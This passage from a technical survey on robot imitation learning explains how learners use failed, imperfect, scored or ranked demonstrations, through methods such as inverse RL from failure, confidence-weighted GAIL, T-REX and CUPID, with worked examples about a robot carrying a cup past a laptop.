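P(x) ∝ N(x; μ₀, Σ₀) · Π [1 − exp(−½ d_k²)]

Here *x* is a complete setting for one attempt, such as a speed and an angle, and d_k is its distance from failed attempt *k*, measured in hole widths. The bracket is 0 at the failed attempt itself and about 0.86 two widths away. The tests used simulated mini-golf and an abstract search task, with failed attempts from six people. The holes helped with some people's data and made the search much worse with others'. In one difficult search, the holes raised the number of trials from 13,000 to about 274,000. The best method overall had no holes and searched around the person's last attempt.

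People improve as they practise, so the last failure is usually the closest to success. A cluster of failures is harder to interpret. Grollman and Billard point out that the person may think success is close, or may have tried everything there, in which case the robot should look elsewhere.

In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard applied the version with many holes to a form of ping-pong. A small humanoid robot launches a ball by hitting a catapult with one arm, then swings a bat at the ball with the other. Thirteen people controlled the robot by joystick and hit the ball in 53 of 266 trials. The algorithm had to find the right launch speed and the right delay before the swing. Starting from five human demonstrations was better than starting from five random settings when it had to learn both, but no better when it had to learn only the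 delay. Players who reached ten successes needed about half as many trials as the algorithm, but after its first success the algorithm was more consistent than they were.

These comparisons don't show what failures alone can teach, because Rai and colleagues fitted a model of success to the players' successful shots and used it both to judge the algorithm's trials and to set the size of the holes. They then ran the learner on the robot, whose motors drift during play, so a winning setting stopped working after about four repetitions. When a setting began to fail, the learner made a hole there and moved to a nearby setting. It scored about six hits in ten, although it controlled only the delay in this test.

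### Failures in inverse reinforcement learning

The donut method finds a motion for one task in one arrangement of objects. If someone moves one of them, the robot needs to know what was wrong with the failed attempts. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, infer a reward function from successes and failures together.

They start from a standard method that uses only successes. It counts how often each feature occurs in an average demonstration, then finds the most random policy with the same counts. That policy chooses actions in the noisily rational way, in proportion to exp(Q). Shiarlis and colleagues keep the matching condition and add a term for the failures:

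maximise H(π) + Σ θ_k z_k − (λ/2) Σ θ_k², where z_k = μ_k(π) − μ_k(failures)

H(π) measures how random the policy is, and μ_k is the count of feature *k*. The gap z_k shows how far the policy's count is from the failures' count. The learner chooses the multipliers θ_k, and λ keeps them small. The best choice is θ_k = z_k/λ, so the added term comes to Σ z_k²/(2λ), a bonus that grows with the squared distance from the failures. In the inferred reward, each feature then has one weight from the successes and another from the failures:

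R(s, a) = Σ (w_k + z_k/λ) · φ_k(s, a)

The five trips round the laptop count as successes, and the three crossings count as failures because they broke the rule. All eight trips reach the shelf, but only the failures pass over the laptop. If λ is 1 and a half-trained policy reaches the shelf 80% of the time and crosses the laptop 40% of the time, the failures contribute a weight of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for reaching the shelf and 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for crossing the laptop. As the policy comes to resemble the successes, the first weight rises to zero and the second falls to −1. Reaching the shelf ends up with no penalty, even though every failure reached it.

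The learner must still match the successes, so the failures can only influence what the successes leave open, such as what to do from a starting position that no successful demonstration covered. In a simulated task where a robot had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle, the standard method inferred a reward that was flat around the obstacle. With the failures added, the inferred reward dipped there.

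Shiarlis and colleagues generated the demonstrations for that task from their own reward functions, so they could score each learner exactly. Their method beat the standard one both when the failures were plain collisions and when the failed trips hit the obstacle but reached the target. It also won when the successes showed only how to reach the target and the failures showed only collisions, so that neither set described the whole task. With plain collisions, the advantage persisted when they raised the successes' starting positions from 5 to 2,000 and kept 5 for the failures.

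They also recorded an expert steering a telepresence robot towards a person 47 times. For safety, they produced 59 failures in a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Since nobody knew the true reward, they fitted one reward function to each set of recordings, treated both as true rewards and generated new demonstrations from them. Their method again did better than the standard one, but they did not run a learned policy on the robot.

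The method needs a success or failure label on every recording, which is often cheap. Shiarlis and colleagues note that it is easy to tell whether a driving attempt went wrong. It also needs a model of how actions change the state, and a list of features that includes whatever went wrong. If the designer lists only "reaches the shelf" and "time taken", the three crossings differ from the detours only in being faster, and the learner will conclude that speed was the mistake. (A later section asks what rules a learner can infer when nobody has stated any.)

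More recent methods rely less on a hand-written list. In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and Zhang use general function approximators for the reward and the policy. In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) train a discriminator on failures and reward the learner for behaving unlike those failures. They describe the results as competitive with existing methods.

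### Right until one step

Suppose a demonstrator carries the cup well for 94 steps and bumps it against the shelf at step 95. A learner that treats the whole attempt as bad will avoid 94 good actions along with the bad one. Shiarlis and colleagues' method can separate the features that were right in a failed attempt from those that were wrong, but it uses totals over the whole attempt and does not identify the step where the error happened.

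Comparing several attempts at the same task can help to find which part of the motion is wrong. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, assume that people are trying to do the task and correct themselves after a failure. The parts of the motion that stay the same in every attempt are then probably right, and the parts that keep changing are probably wrong in all of them. This is the reasoning behind the formula for ε. It works for the lifts of 32 and 36 cm because the height varies. If both people had lifted the cup 34 cm, the variance would be zero and the robot would copy the mistake.

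A person can also use subgoals to split a task into parts, then give further demonstrations only for the parts where the learner struggles (Pan and Shen, 2018, *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). On simple path-planning tasks, the learner needed a fraction of the demonstrations that an ordinary one did. This locates the trouble in one part of the task, such as lifting the cup, which may be enough.

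Value estimates can show which step was faulty without a person's help, provided that successes and failures pass through the same states. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses implicit Q-learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings. The method estimates a Q-value for each action and a value V(s) for each state, and V(s) gives more weight to the better actions recorded there. Suppose that half the recorded actions at a fork lead to a goal worth 1 and half lead to a collision worth −1. With the paper's settings, the fork is worth 0.4, compared with a plain average of 0. The steps leading up to the fork keep a positive value, and only the wrong turn gets −1.

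The policy then imitates each recorded action with weight exp(Q − V). At the fork, this is exp(0.6) = 1.82 for the good turn and exp(−1.4) = 0.25 for the bad one. Both weights are positive, so the policy still takes the bad turn 0.25/2.07 = 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues avoid this by training the value estimates on all the recordings and the policy only on the successes. Failures then affect only how much weight each successful action gets. Without the recorded collisions, the fork would be worth 1 and the good turn would get a weight of exp(0) = 1 instead of 1.82. The collisions also lower the value of the fork, so a successful step towards it gets less weight than a successful step from the same place to somewhere safer.

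Wang and colleagues recorded a simulated wheeled robot crossing a cluttered room, with nine successful steps for every step from a run that ended in a collision. They trained four learners and tested them in that room and two others. These are the average rates:

| Learner | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Implicit Q-learning on successes | 83.3% | 12.3% |
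| Implicit Q-learning on everything, mixed together | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Failures used for the value estimates only | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Mixing in the failures made the robot perform worse than leaving them out, as the objection predicts. Using them only for the value estimates gave a small gain, and the reported spreads overlap. In tests on a real wheeled robot and a four-legged one, only the learner that used failures this way completed the courses without crashing or getting stuck. Wang and colleagues show individual routes from these tests but give no success rates.

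Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, compare a model of success with a model of failure at every step. They work with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and produce robot movements. Their system starts from an existing model, π0.5, and collects the model's own failed attempts, so nobody has to demonstrate a failure. It has two action generators that share the rest of the network, one trained on successes and the other on failures. Each generator starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several rounds. In every round, the system combines the two predictions:

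prediction = success − λ · failure, with λ = α · (1 − cos(success, failure))

When the two predictions point the same way, the cosine is 1 and λ is 0. λ rises to α when they are at right angles and to 2α when they are opposed. The predictions probably agree while the arm is still reaching for the cup, so the failure model has little effect during the part that failed attempts got right.

Zheng and colleagues tested each version on five simulated tasks, with 150 runs per task. A motion planner, which is conventional software for computing a path, had also turned some of the failures into successes, and they added these to the training data. The columns show the success rate as they added each part:

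| Task | Successes only | Plus corrected failures | Plus constant λ | Plus adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 71.3% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| Lift a peg upright | 70.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 90.7% |
| Pull a cube to a target | 60.0% | 92.0% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| Put a bowl on a plate and a spoon on the bowl | 38.6% | 45.3% | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| Put a can and a banana on plates | 39.3% | 56.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |

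The adaptive version beat the constant one on every task, even though Zheng and colleagues had tuned the constant. The gap was widest on the two longer tasks, where a failed attempt can go well for longer before it fails. Averaged over the five tasks, success rose by 24 points, of which 14 came from the corrected failures and 10 from steering away from the raw ones. More than half of the benefit therefore depended on a planner that could already do the task. Steering helped even without the planner, raising success on the bowl-and-spoon task from 38.6% to 50.7%. The peg results are less certain, because Zheng and colleagues give two figures, 80.0% and 76.7%, for what appears to be the same baseline.

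Too much steering hurts performance. Raising α from 1 to 5 lowered cube-stacking success to 76.0%, slightly below the rate without steering. On a real arm, a single trained model picked up a yellow cube in 25 of 50 trials without steering and in 46 of 50 with it.

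## How do confidence scores let a learner discount bad demonstrations?

A success-or-failure label sorts demonstrations into two groups, but quality is usually a matter of degree, and even a good attempt contains some poor steps. Many methods therefore score each step. The confidence score r(x) is the probability that the state-action pair x = (s, a) came from a good demonstrator. It lets a learner give reliable steps more weight than doubtful ones without discarding any.

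### From a score to a weight

Suppose the recordings mix the work of good and bad demonstrators, and a share α of the pairs comes from the good ones. The distribution of pairs in the recordings is then:

p(x) = α · p_good(x) + (1 − α) · p_bad(x)

The learner wants to imitate p_good but can only draw samples from p. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given pair came from a good demonstrator is the good demonstrators' part of p(x) divided by the whole:

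r(x) = α · p_good(x) / p(x)

Rearranging gives:

p_good(x) = (r(x) / α) · p(x)

A learner that weights each recorded pair by r(x)/α therefore trains, on average, as if only good demonstrators had made the recordings. For behaviour cloning, this means minimising the sum of −(r(x)/α) · log π(a | s). The share α equals the average score, so it doesn't need to be measured separately.

In the kitchen example, suppose someone scores the eight demonstrations that reached the shelf at 0.9 and the two that missed at 0.1. The average score is α = 0.74, so each successful demonstration counts 0.9/0.74 = 1.22 times and each miss counts 0.14 times. If all ten are equally long, the misses' share of the weight falls from 20% to 0.2/7.4 = 3%. The three crossings also reached the shelf, so their share rises from 30% to 2.7/7.4 = 36%, and the share of the five detours rises from 50% to 61%. A robot that clones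 the weighted data puts the cup on the shelf 97% of the time, but it carries the cup over the laptop more often than it would without the scores.

*Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) notes that a weight can apply to a single pair, a segment or a whole trajectory. One score for a whole demonstration takes little effort to supply, but, like a failure label, it can't identify which step was bad.

### Scoring only a few steps

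Few people would score every step of every recording. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) developed two methods that need scores for only some of the steps. They argue that scoring is often easier than demonstrating, since a basketball fan can recognise a good play without being able to make it.

The two-step method, 2IWIL, first trains a classifier to predict the missing scores. An ordinary classifier needs examples labeled "good" or "bad". Here, each scored pair counts as *r* of a good example and 1 − r of a bad one, so its loss is:

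r · ℓ(good) + (1 − r) · ℓ(bad) = r · [ℓ(good) − ℓ(bad)] + ℓ(bad)

ℓ(good) is the classifier's loss if the pair's true label is "good", and ℓ(bad) is its loss if the label is "bad". The last term on the right doesn't contain the score, so the learner can average it over every pair, scored or not, which makes the estimate steadier when scores are scarce. In the second step, the method runs GAIL and counts each demonstrated pair r/α times when it trains the discriminator.

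Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the second step. The other method, IC-GAIL, avoids this by not predicting scores at all. It leaves the recordings as they are and changes what the discriminator compares them with, which is now a blend of the learner's own behaviour and the bad demonstrations:

p′(x) = α · p_learner(x) + (1 − α) · p_bad(x)

Since the recordings contain the same bad part in the same proportion, the blend matches them only if p_learner equals p_good. IC-GAIL still needs some scores, because it builds the bad part from the scored pairs, weighting each one by (1 − r)/(1 − α). It also has trouble when α is small, because the learner then makes up so little of the blend that its behaviour hardly affects its reward. Wu and colleagues set the learner's share to 70% in their experiments, although only about a third of the data was good, and accepted the resulting bias.

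2IWIL and IC-GAIL were tested on five simulated bodies that had to run, walk, swim or hop. The demonstrations for each body were equal numbers of state-action pairs from an optimal policy and from two half-trained ones. A classifier stood in for human judges and scored 20% of the pairs, from 500 of 2,500 for the running task to only 4 of 20 for the hopping task. Both methods did much better than GAIL trained without scores, though they gained least on the two-legged walker. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but came close to the optimal policy on four of the five tasks. GAIL trained on only the scored pairs, weighted by their scores, did worse than either method, so the unscored pairs helped.

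Wu and colleagues also added random noise to the scores on one task, a four-legged runner, and both methods still performed well. This is probably because the score enters each method's formula only as a multiplier, so errors that average zero should largely cancel out over many pairs. The errors don't cancel if a judge always overrates the same kind of step.

### Learning the weights from a ranking

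It is hard to say whether a step deserves 0.6 or 0.7, and easier to say which of two attempts was better. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, use such comparisons to learn a weight w(x) for every pair. Their method, CAIL, has two losses. The inner loss measures how well the learner imitates the weighted demonstrations, and the outer loss measures how good the result is. Each round makes three updates:

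1. θ′ = θ − μ · ∇_θ L_inner(θ, w)
2. w ← w − η · ∇_w L_outer(θ′)
3. θ ← θ − μ · ∇_θ L_inner(θ, w)

Here θ is the learner's parameters, and μ and η are step sizes. The first update is a trial that the learner later discards. The second raises the weight of pairs that improved the trial's result and lowers the weight of pairs that made it worse. The third trains the learner with the new weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that the outer loss keeps falling if the two losses push the parameters in roughly the same direction.

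The outer loss needs some independent evidence of quality. Zhang and colleagues use a ranking of a few demonstrations, together with an imitation method called AIRL, whose discriminator also supplies a reward function. For each ranked pair in which τ₁ is better than τ₂, the loss is approximately:

max(0, R(τ₂) − R(τ₁))

This is zero when the learned reward puts the two in the right order, and otherwise it grows with the size of the error.

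They ranked 5% of the demonstrations in each of four tasks. In the last two, an arm had to pick up a bottle, carry it past an obstacle and stand it on a platform. The table gives the total reward each learner earned, where higher is better:

| Task | CAIL | 2IWIL | AIRL without weights | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching a point | −7.8 | −23.1 | −25.9 | −4.3 |
| Four-legged runner | 3,826 | 3,474 | 3,016 | 4,787 |
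| Simulated arm with a bottle | −62.9 | −120.6 | −237.0 | −35.4 |
| Real arm with a bottle | −34.3 | −52.4 | −597.8 | −31.1 |

CAIL delivered the bottle without a collision in all 100 trials, both in simulation and on the real arm. AIRL without weights succeeded in 87 trials in simulation and 33 on the real arm. CAIL's lead over 2IWIL was not statistically significant on the runner (p = 0.14) or the simulated arm (p = 0.10), even though the comparison put 2IWIL at a disadvantage. 2IWIL needs scores rather than a ranking, so Zhang and colleagues gave it evenly spaced scores derived from the ranking. If someone ranked two equally careful detours and a miss, the scores would be 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second detour would count half as much as the first.

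On the reaching task, CAIL did about as well with two ranked demonstrations (−8.0) as with all 200 (−7.8). On the runner, it learned the best policy of any method after Zhang and colleagues removed every optimal demonstration.

The bottle task resembles the cup task, but its reward function subtracts 2,000 points if the arm moves the obstacle, so ranking demonstrations by reward puts those with collisions at the bottom. If the cup demonstrations were ranked only by success and speed, CAIL would probably raise the weights of the crossings.

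### Borrowing scores from another environment

Sometimes scores exist for a similar robot or a simulator but not for the robot at hand. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) train a scorer in one environment, the source, and transfer it to another, the target. An encoder network maps each source state-action pair to a point in an abstract space, and a decoder network turns that point into a score. They then freeze both networks and train a new encoder for the target until a discriminator can't distinguish target points from source points. The frozen decoder can then score the target pairs.

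Cao and colleagues match short sequences of steps, and of predicted scores, as well as single steps, because matching single steps alone can pair the wrong ones. In their example of a robot making a burger, placing the bottom bun could be matched with placing the top one.

In one simulated test, an arm with five working joints had to reach the centre of a plate without hitting the sides, and the confidence scores came from a seven-joint arm. When the demonstrations mixed good attempts with ones that ran out of time, GAIL succeeded 42.8% of the time without weights, 92.8% with the transferred scores and 100% with true scores. A simpler version that matched only single steps, and not their scores, reached 31.2%, worse than using no scores. In a harder setup with collisions and less comparable sensor readings, the transferred scores raised success from 21.2% to 52.4%, compared with 59.6% for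 true scores.

The method assumes that every situation in the target has a counterpart in the source. If the scored recordings came from a kitchen without a laptop, nothing in them would correspond to a cup above a laptop, so the borrowed scores would be unreliable where the rule applies.

### Ignoring bad steps or penalising them

A score of zero can mean two things in training. Under the weight r/α, the step simply drops out. In the blended version that IC-GAIL uses, the learner loses reward for taking it. Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, a paper that first appeared as a preprint in December 2023, compare the two. In their penalising version, the reward for a step is:

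2 · (r − α · k)

Here *k* is how often the learner takes the step, relative to how often the demonstrators took it. With α = 0.74 and k = 1, a step with a score of 0.9 earns 0.32, and a step with a score of 0 loses 1.48.

The scores come from a rule that Bu and colleagues set by hand. A movement straight at the target scores 1, and the score falls as the heading turns away from the target, down to 0 beyond a chosen angle. They recorded people steering a simulated arm to grasp an object and sorted the recordings into quick, slow and failed ones. These are the average success rates over eight mixtures of the three, with the angle set to 60° and the averages worked out from their reported figures:

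| Treatment of steps with a score of 0 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kept, as ordinary steps | 43% |
| Dropped | 70% |
| Dropped, and the rest weighted by score | 73% |
| Penalised, and the rest weighted by score | 83% |

Penalising gives the learner evidence about what to avoid, but it does more damage when a score is wrong. At an angle of 10°, the rule classified some good steps as noise, which made the penalising version perform worse.

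The rule also suits only tasks where a straight path is best. Suppose the shelf is 60 cm away and a careful demonstrator sets out at 45° to the left of it. Once the cup has moved 13 cm forward, its heading is 60° away from the direction of the shelf, and the rest of the outward leg scores 0, while the crossing scores 1 throughout. The penalising version would teach the robot to avoid the steps that keep the cup clear of the laptop. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that obstacles make the angle hard to set. The score also ignored their instruction to demonstrators not to touch the table. In tests, the robot touched the table 8 times with the penalising version and 17 times with the dropping version.

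### The scorer's idea of quality

A confidence score depends on what data its scorer uses. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven automatic quality scorers on a simulated task of picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. In 40% of the demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object. Five scorers used only the arm's actions, and none of the five was clearly better than chance at detecting this error. One that rewarded smooth movement rated a defective demonstration above a clean one about three times in four.

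Bedi then trained policies on the demonstrations that each scorer rated highest. The smoothness score gave 27% success, compared with 36% for no selection and 63% for clean demonstrations only. With three runs per scorer, the drop from 36% to 27% could be chance. The best scorer, which also used the states the arm passed through, reached 48%. The five scorers failed to detect the error partly because Bedi chose one that barely shows in the actions, but the crossings are similar, since the arm's motion doesn't show that there is a laptop underneath.

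Methods that estimate quality without supplied scores, which the next section covers, don't fully avoid this dependence. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) infer each demonstrator's skill from differences between the recordings, but they still ask an expert about at least one step to determine which of the two kinds of behaviour is good. Quality is also separate from feasibility, meaning whether the robot can physically carry out the motion. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) addresses feasibility.

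The cup scores of 0.9 and 0.1 came from someone who looked only at where the cup ended up. Someone who also valued speed might give 0.9 to the crossings, 0.5 to the detours and 0.1 to the misses, and the crossings would get 2.7/5.4 = 50% of the weight. Someone who knew the rule about the laptop might give 0.9 to the detours and 0.1 to everything else. The detours would get 4.5/5 = 90% of the weight and the crossings 6%, so a robot that cloned the weighted data would still carry the cup over the laptop in about 6 runs out of 100.

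## Can the quality of demonstrations be judged without scoring them by hand?

Scoring ten cup recordings by hand takes a few minutes, but the largest robot datasets contain millions of recordings. Researchers have tried to judge quality from rough rankings, a few trusted recordings, differences between demonstrators, and the trained robot's successes and failures. Each approach relies on an assumption about what marks a good demonstration, and that assumption matters most when the majority of demonstrators share a fault.

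### Ranking demonstrations and going beyond the best

T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, needs only a rough order from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give each state a reward, so that better recordings get higher totals. For a pair in which τ₂ ranks above τ₁, the model is:

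P(τ₂ better than τ₁) = exp(R(τ₂)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))]

This is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1. The loss is −log P, summed over the ranked pairs. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if its totals are equal, but only 0.05 if the better recording leads by 3. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the inferred reward.

A reward function that fits a ranking of demonstrations can score new behavior above the best of them. Suppose three detours round the laptop take 12, 10 and 8 seconds, and the faster ones rank higher. A reward function that subtracts one unit per second fits this order, and it also scores a six-second detour above all three.

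Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game they recorded 12 attempts by a learning program at different stages of its training, ranked them by true score, and hid the score display from the reward network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as high in four. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration. Two standard imitation methods scored below the average demonstration in nearly every game.

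T-REX sometimes scored well without inferring the right reward. In Q*bert it scored 32,346, against 800 for the best demonstration, but the inferred reward matched the true score poorly. The policy had found a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, which was to lure an enemy off the edge. In Pong, the inferred reward favoured long games, whoever won. In Hero, T-REX scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

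T-REX can work even when the ranking contains mistakes. Paid workers compared pairs of Atari videos and ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For simulated walking robots, Brown and colleagues replaced the true ranking with the order in which the learning program had produced the recordings. The results were similar on most tests, so recordings of someone practising, ranked from earliest to latest, may be enough, provided that the person improved.

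*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) describes D-REX, which creates the ranking automatically. D-REX clones the demonstrator, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random noise, and ranks the noisier runs lower. T-REX then learns from that ranking. Pan and colleagues object that performance may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks, and that D-REX treats all demonstrations as coming from one kind of demonstrator.

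The method fails when most demonstrations share a fault. If most people carry the cup over the laptop, the cloned policy does too. With enough noise, the cup sometimes strays far enough to miss the laptop, and D-REX ranks those runs below the noise-free crossings. A human ranking based on speed has the same flaw, and extrapolation makes it worse because the learner searches for a crossing even faster than the ones it saw.

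### Comparing with a few trusted recordings

Another approach starts with a small set of recordings that someone trusts and a large mixed set of unknown quality. A discriminator learns to tell the two sets apart, and the learner gives more weight to mixed steps that resemble the trusted ones. The difficulty is that the mixed set also contains good steps, which the discriminator shouldn't learn to reject. Discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC) corrects for this in its loss, which *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) gives as:

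η · E_trusted[−log D] + E_mixed[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_trusted[−log(1 − D)]

E is an average over the named set, and η can be read as the share of the mixed set that is as good as the trusted one. The second term treats every mixed step as bad. The third term subtracts the part of that penalty that falls on the good steps. For a discriminator that sees only the state and action, the loss is lowest at:

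D(x) = η · p_trusted(x) / p_mixed(x)

This is the confidence score from the previous section, now estimated from a few trusted recordings.

Suppose the robot's owner adds some trusted recordings that all go round the laptop to the left, and sets η to 0.3, the share of such trips among the ten. The left detours then score 0.3 × 1/0.3 = 1, and the crossings score 0 while over the laptop. Steps that every recording shares, such as closing the gripper, score about 0.3, so the learner still learns something from the crossings. But the two detours to the right also score 0, although nothing is wrong with them. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) raises this objection and proposes weighting an action by how much it would improve on the current policy.

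DemoDICE works with whole patterns of behaviour. Let d be how often a policy takes each action in each state. *CEIL* (2023) gives the quantity that DemoDICE maximises as:

−KL(d_policy ‖ d_trusted) − α · KL(d_policy ‖ d_mixed)

KL is the most common measure of the difference between two distributions. The first term pulls the policy towards the trusted behaviour. The second keeps it close to what the mixed recordings cover, because the learner can't try out anything else. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes how this is done in practice. A discriminator supplies a reward, a value network then estimates where each step leads, and weighted cloning produces the policy. A step can therefore gain weight by leading to good situations later, even if it doesn't look like a trusted step.

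Neither method is reliable on every kind of mixed data. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) tested both with extra data from a noisy expert and with the full history of a learning program. Each method did well with only one of these sources, while a plain classifier used to weight the data in proportion to p_trusted/p_mixed did well with both. The paper attributes DWBC's uneven results to its discriminator, which also receives the current policy's probability for each action, so its output need not equal that ratio.

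*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) finds that when the trusted set is far smaller than the mixed set, the discriminator becomes biased and the weights become unreliable. But this approach can still work when most demonstrators share a fault. If nine people in ten cross the laptop, a few trusted recordings that go around it still mark the crossings as different. This no longer works if the trusted recordings contain the fault too.

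### Estimating each person's skill

If the learner knows who made each recording, nobody needs to pick out trusted ones. ILEED, from *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), assumes that everyone is attempting the same good policy with different amounts of noise, and fits the policy and each person's skill together. It therefore rates people as more skilled when their actions are consistent and agree with those of others. If four people release the cup at the same spot and a fifth releases it at scattered spots, the simplest explanation is one correct spot and one unskilled person. Skill can vary by situation, so someone can be good at grasping and poor at placing.

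ILEED models a lack of skill only as noise, so someone who carries the cup over the laptop every time looks like an expert. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, add a bias for each person. Demonstrator *i* chooses actions according to:

π_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i · Q_i(s, a))

Q_i is the Q-value under the reward weights θ + ε_i. The weights θ are the true ones, which everyone shares, ε_i is the person's bias about what matters, and β_i is the person's precision. The learner compares the features in each person's recordings with those the model predicts, and calls the difference gap_i. It then adjusts its estimates in these directions:

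- θ: Σ β_i · gap_i
- ε_i: β_i · gap_i

Precise people therefore have more influence on the shared reward.

The recordings show only the sum θ + ε_i, the shared weights plus each person's deviation from them. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood but isn't the only value that does. Suppose two people behave as if passing over the laptop has a weight of −5, and a third as if it has a weight of 0. A shared weight of −5 with one careless person fits this behaviour perfectly, and so does a shared weight of 0 with two overcautious people.

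The training procedure breaks the tie. If all β_i stay at 1, every estimate starts at zero and the steps are of equal size, the updates above keep θ equal to the sum of the ε_i. The shared weight then settles at (−5 − 5 + 0)/4 = −2.5. With one careful person and nine who ignore the laptop, it settles at −5/11, or about −0.45, and the careful person appears to be the one with the bias. The estimate follows the majority, whatever the majority does. Asking an expert about a single step, as Pan and colleagues do, adds information from outside the recordings. (The bias may also reflect a legitimate difference in what people want, which is the subject of the next section.)

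### Tracing results back to demonstrations

The trained policy's own performance can also show which demonstrations helped. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, train a policy on all the recordings, run it on the robot, and mark each run R = 1 for a success or R = −1 for a failure. They then estimate how each demonstration affected those runs:

influence of a demonstration = average over runs of (R / H) · Σ Σ e

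H is the number of steps in a run. The double sum covers every pair of a step in the run and a step in the demonstration. For each pair, *e* estimates how much more likely the robot's action would have become if training had given the demonstrated step slightly more weight. A demonstration scores high if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and low if it did so for failed runs. The method then drops the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or picks the highest-scoring ones from a new batch.

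In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. Before curation, the policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. A method that scores demonstrations by their consistency rated the picking-up demonstrations as worse because they varied more, and its policy kept sliding. CUPID could correct a fault shared by most of the demonstrations because it relied on the outcomes of trial runs. In a second task, taking a book from a shelf, it raised success from 44% to 84%. It used only 25 trial runs on each real-robot task.

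On a set of simulated tasks with human quality ratings, policies trained on CUPID's selections matched or beat those from a method that selected better-rated demonstrations. How much data to remove depends on the task. Removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on one task, while about 15% of the demonstrations were enough on another. CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so it ignores the combined effect of the ones it selects.

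If the kitchen robot's trial runs are marked only by the goal test, CUPID would drop the two demonstrations that miss and probably keep the three that cross over the laptop. If the person marking the runs also counts a pass over the laptop as a failure, those three would lose their advantage. This applies the laptop rule to the demonstrations without anyone scoring them, but only if the robot breaks the rule in some trial runs.

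DataMIL (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) scores training data without trial runs. It fits a model that predicts a policy's performance by adding up one score per training example. It gets the scores either by training many policies on random subsets and fitting the sum to the results, or by calculating how performance would respond to a small change in each example's weight. It measures performance by how well the policy predicts the actions in a few held-out demonstrations of the target task.

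On one simulated task, a policy trained on only the top-scoring 10% of the examples succeeded seven times as often as one trained on all of them. Across 50 such tasks, DataMIL outperformed the best earlier methods by 10%. Dass and colleagues also tested a shortcut on one task, replacing trial runs with held-out demonstrations, and success fell only slightly. But this shortcut makes the method depend on trusted recordings again. If the held-out demonstrations show movement across the laptop, DataMIL favours data that teach the robot to move across it.

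### Using the good part of poor data

Selection keeps or drops a whole recording or a whole stretch of one. But a jerky recording can still show the right route, and a recording of the wrong task can still contain a good grasp. Two 2026 papers separate the useful parts from the flawed ones using a property of policies that generate movements from random noise.

During training, a diffusion policy sees recorded movements with noise added and learns to recover the originals. Heavy noise hides a recording's small jerks and leaves only its broad route, so the policy learns the overall plan. At low noise, it learns fine details such as how to close the gripper. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy on good data at every noise level and on poor data only at the levels where it is sound. The method can find the lower limit for jerky data by training a classifier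 to tell poor movements from good ones and taking the lowest noise level at which the classifier can no longer distinguish them.

They compared this with training on the good set alone and with mixing in the poor set at the best fixed weight:

| Task and poor data | Good set only | Mixed, with a fixed weight | Poor data at some noise levels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, jerky routes | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
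| Robot arm among obstacles, jerky routes | 46.0% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Sorting blocks, colours in the wrong bins | 61.0% | 22.7% | 93.3% |

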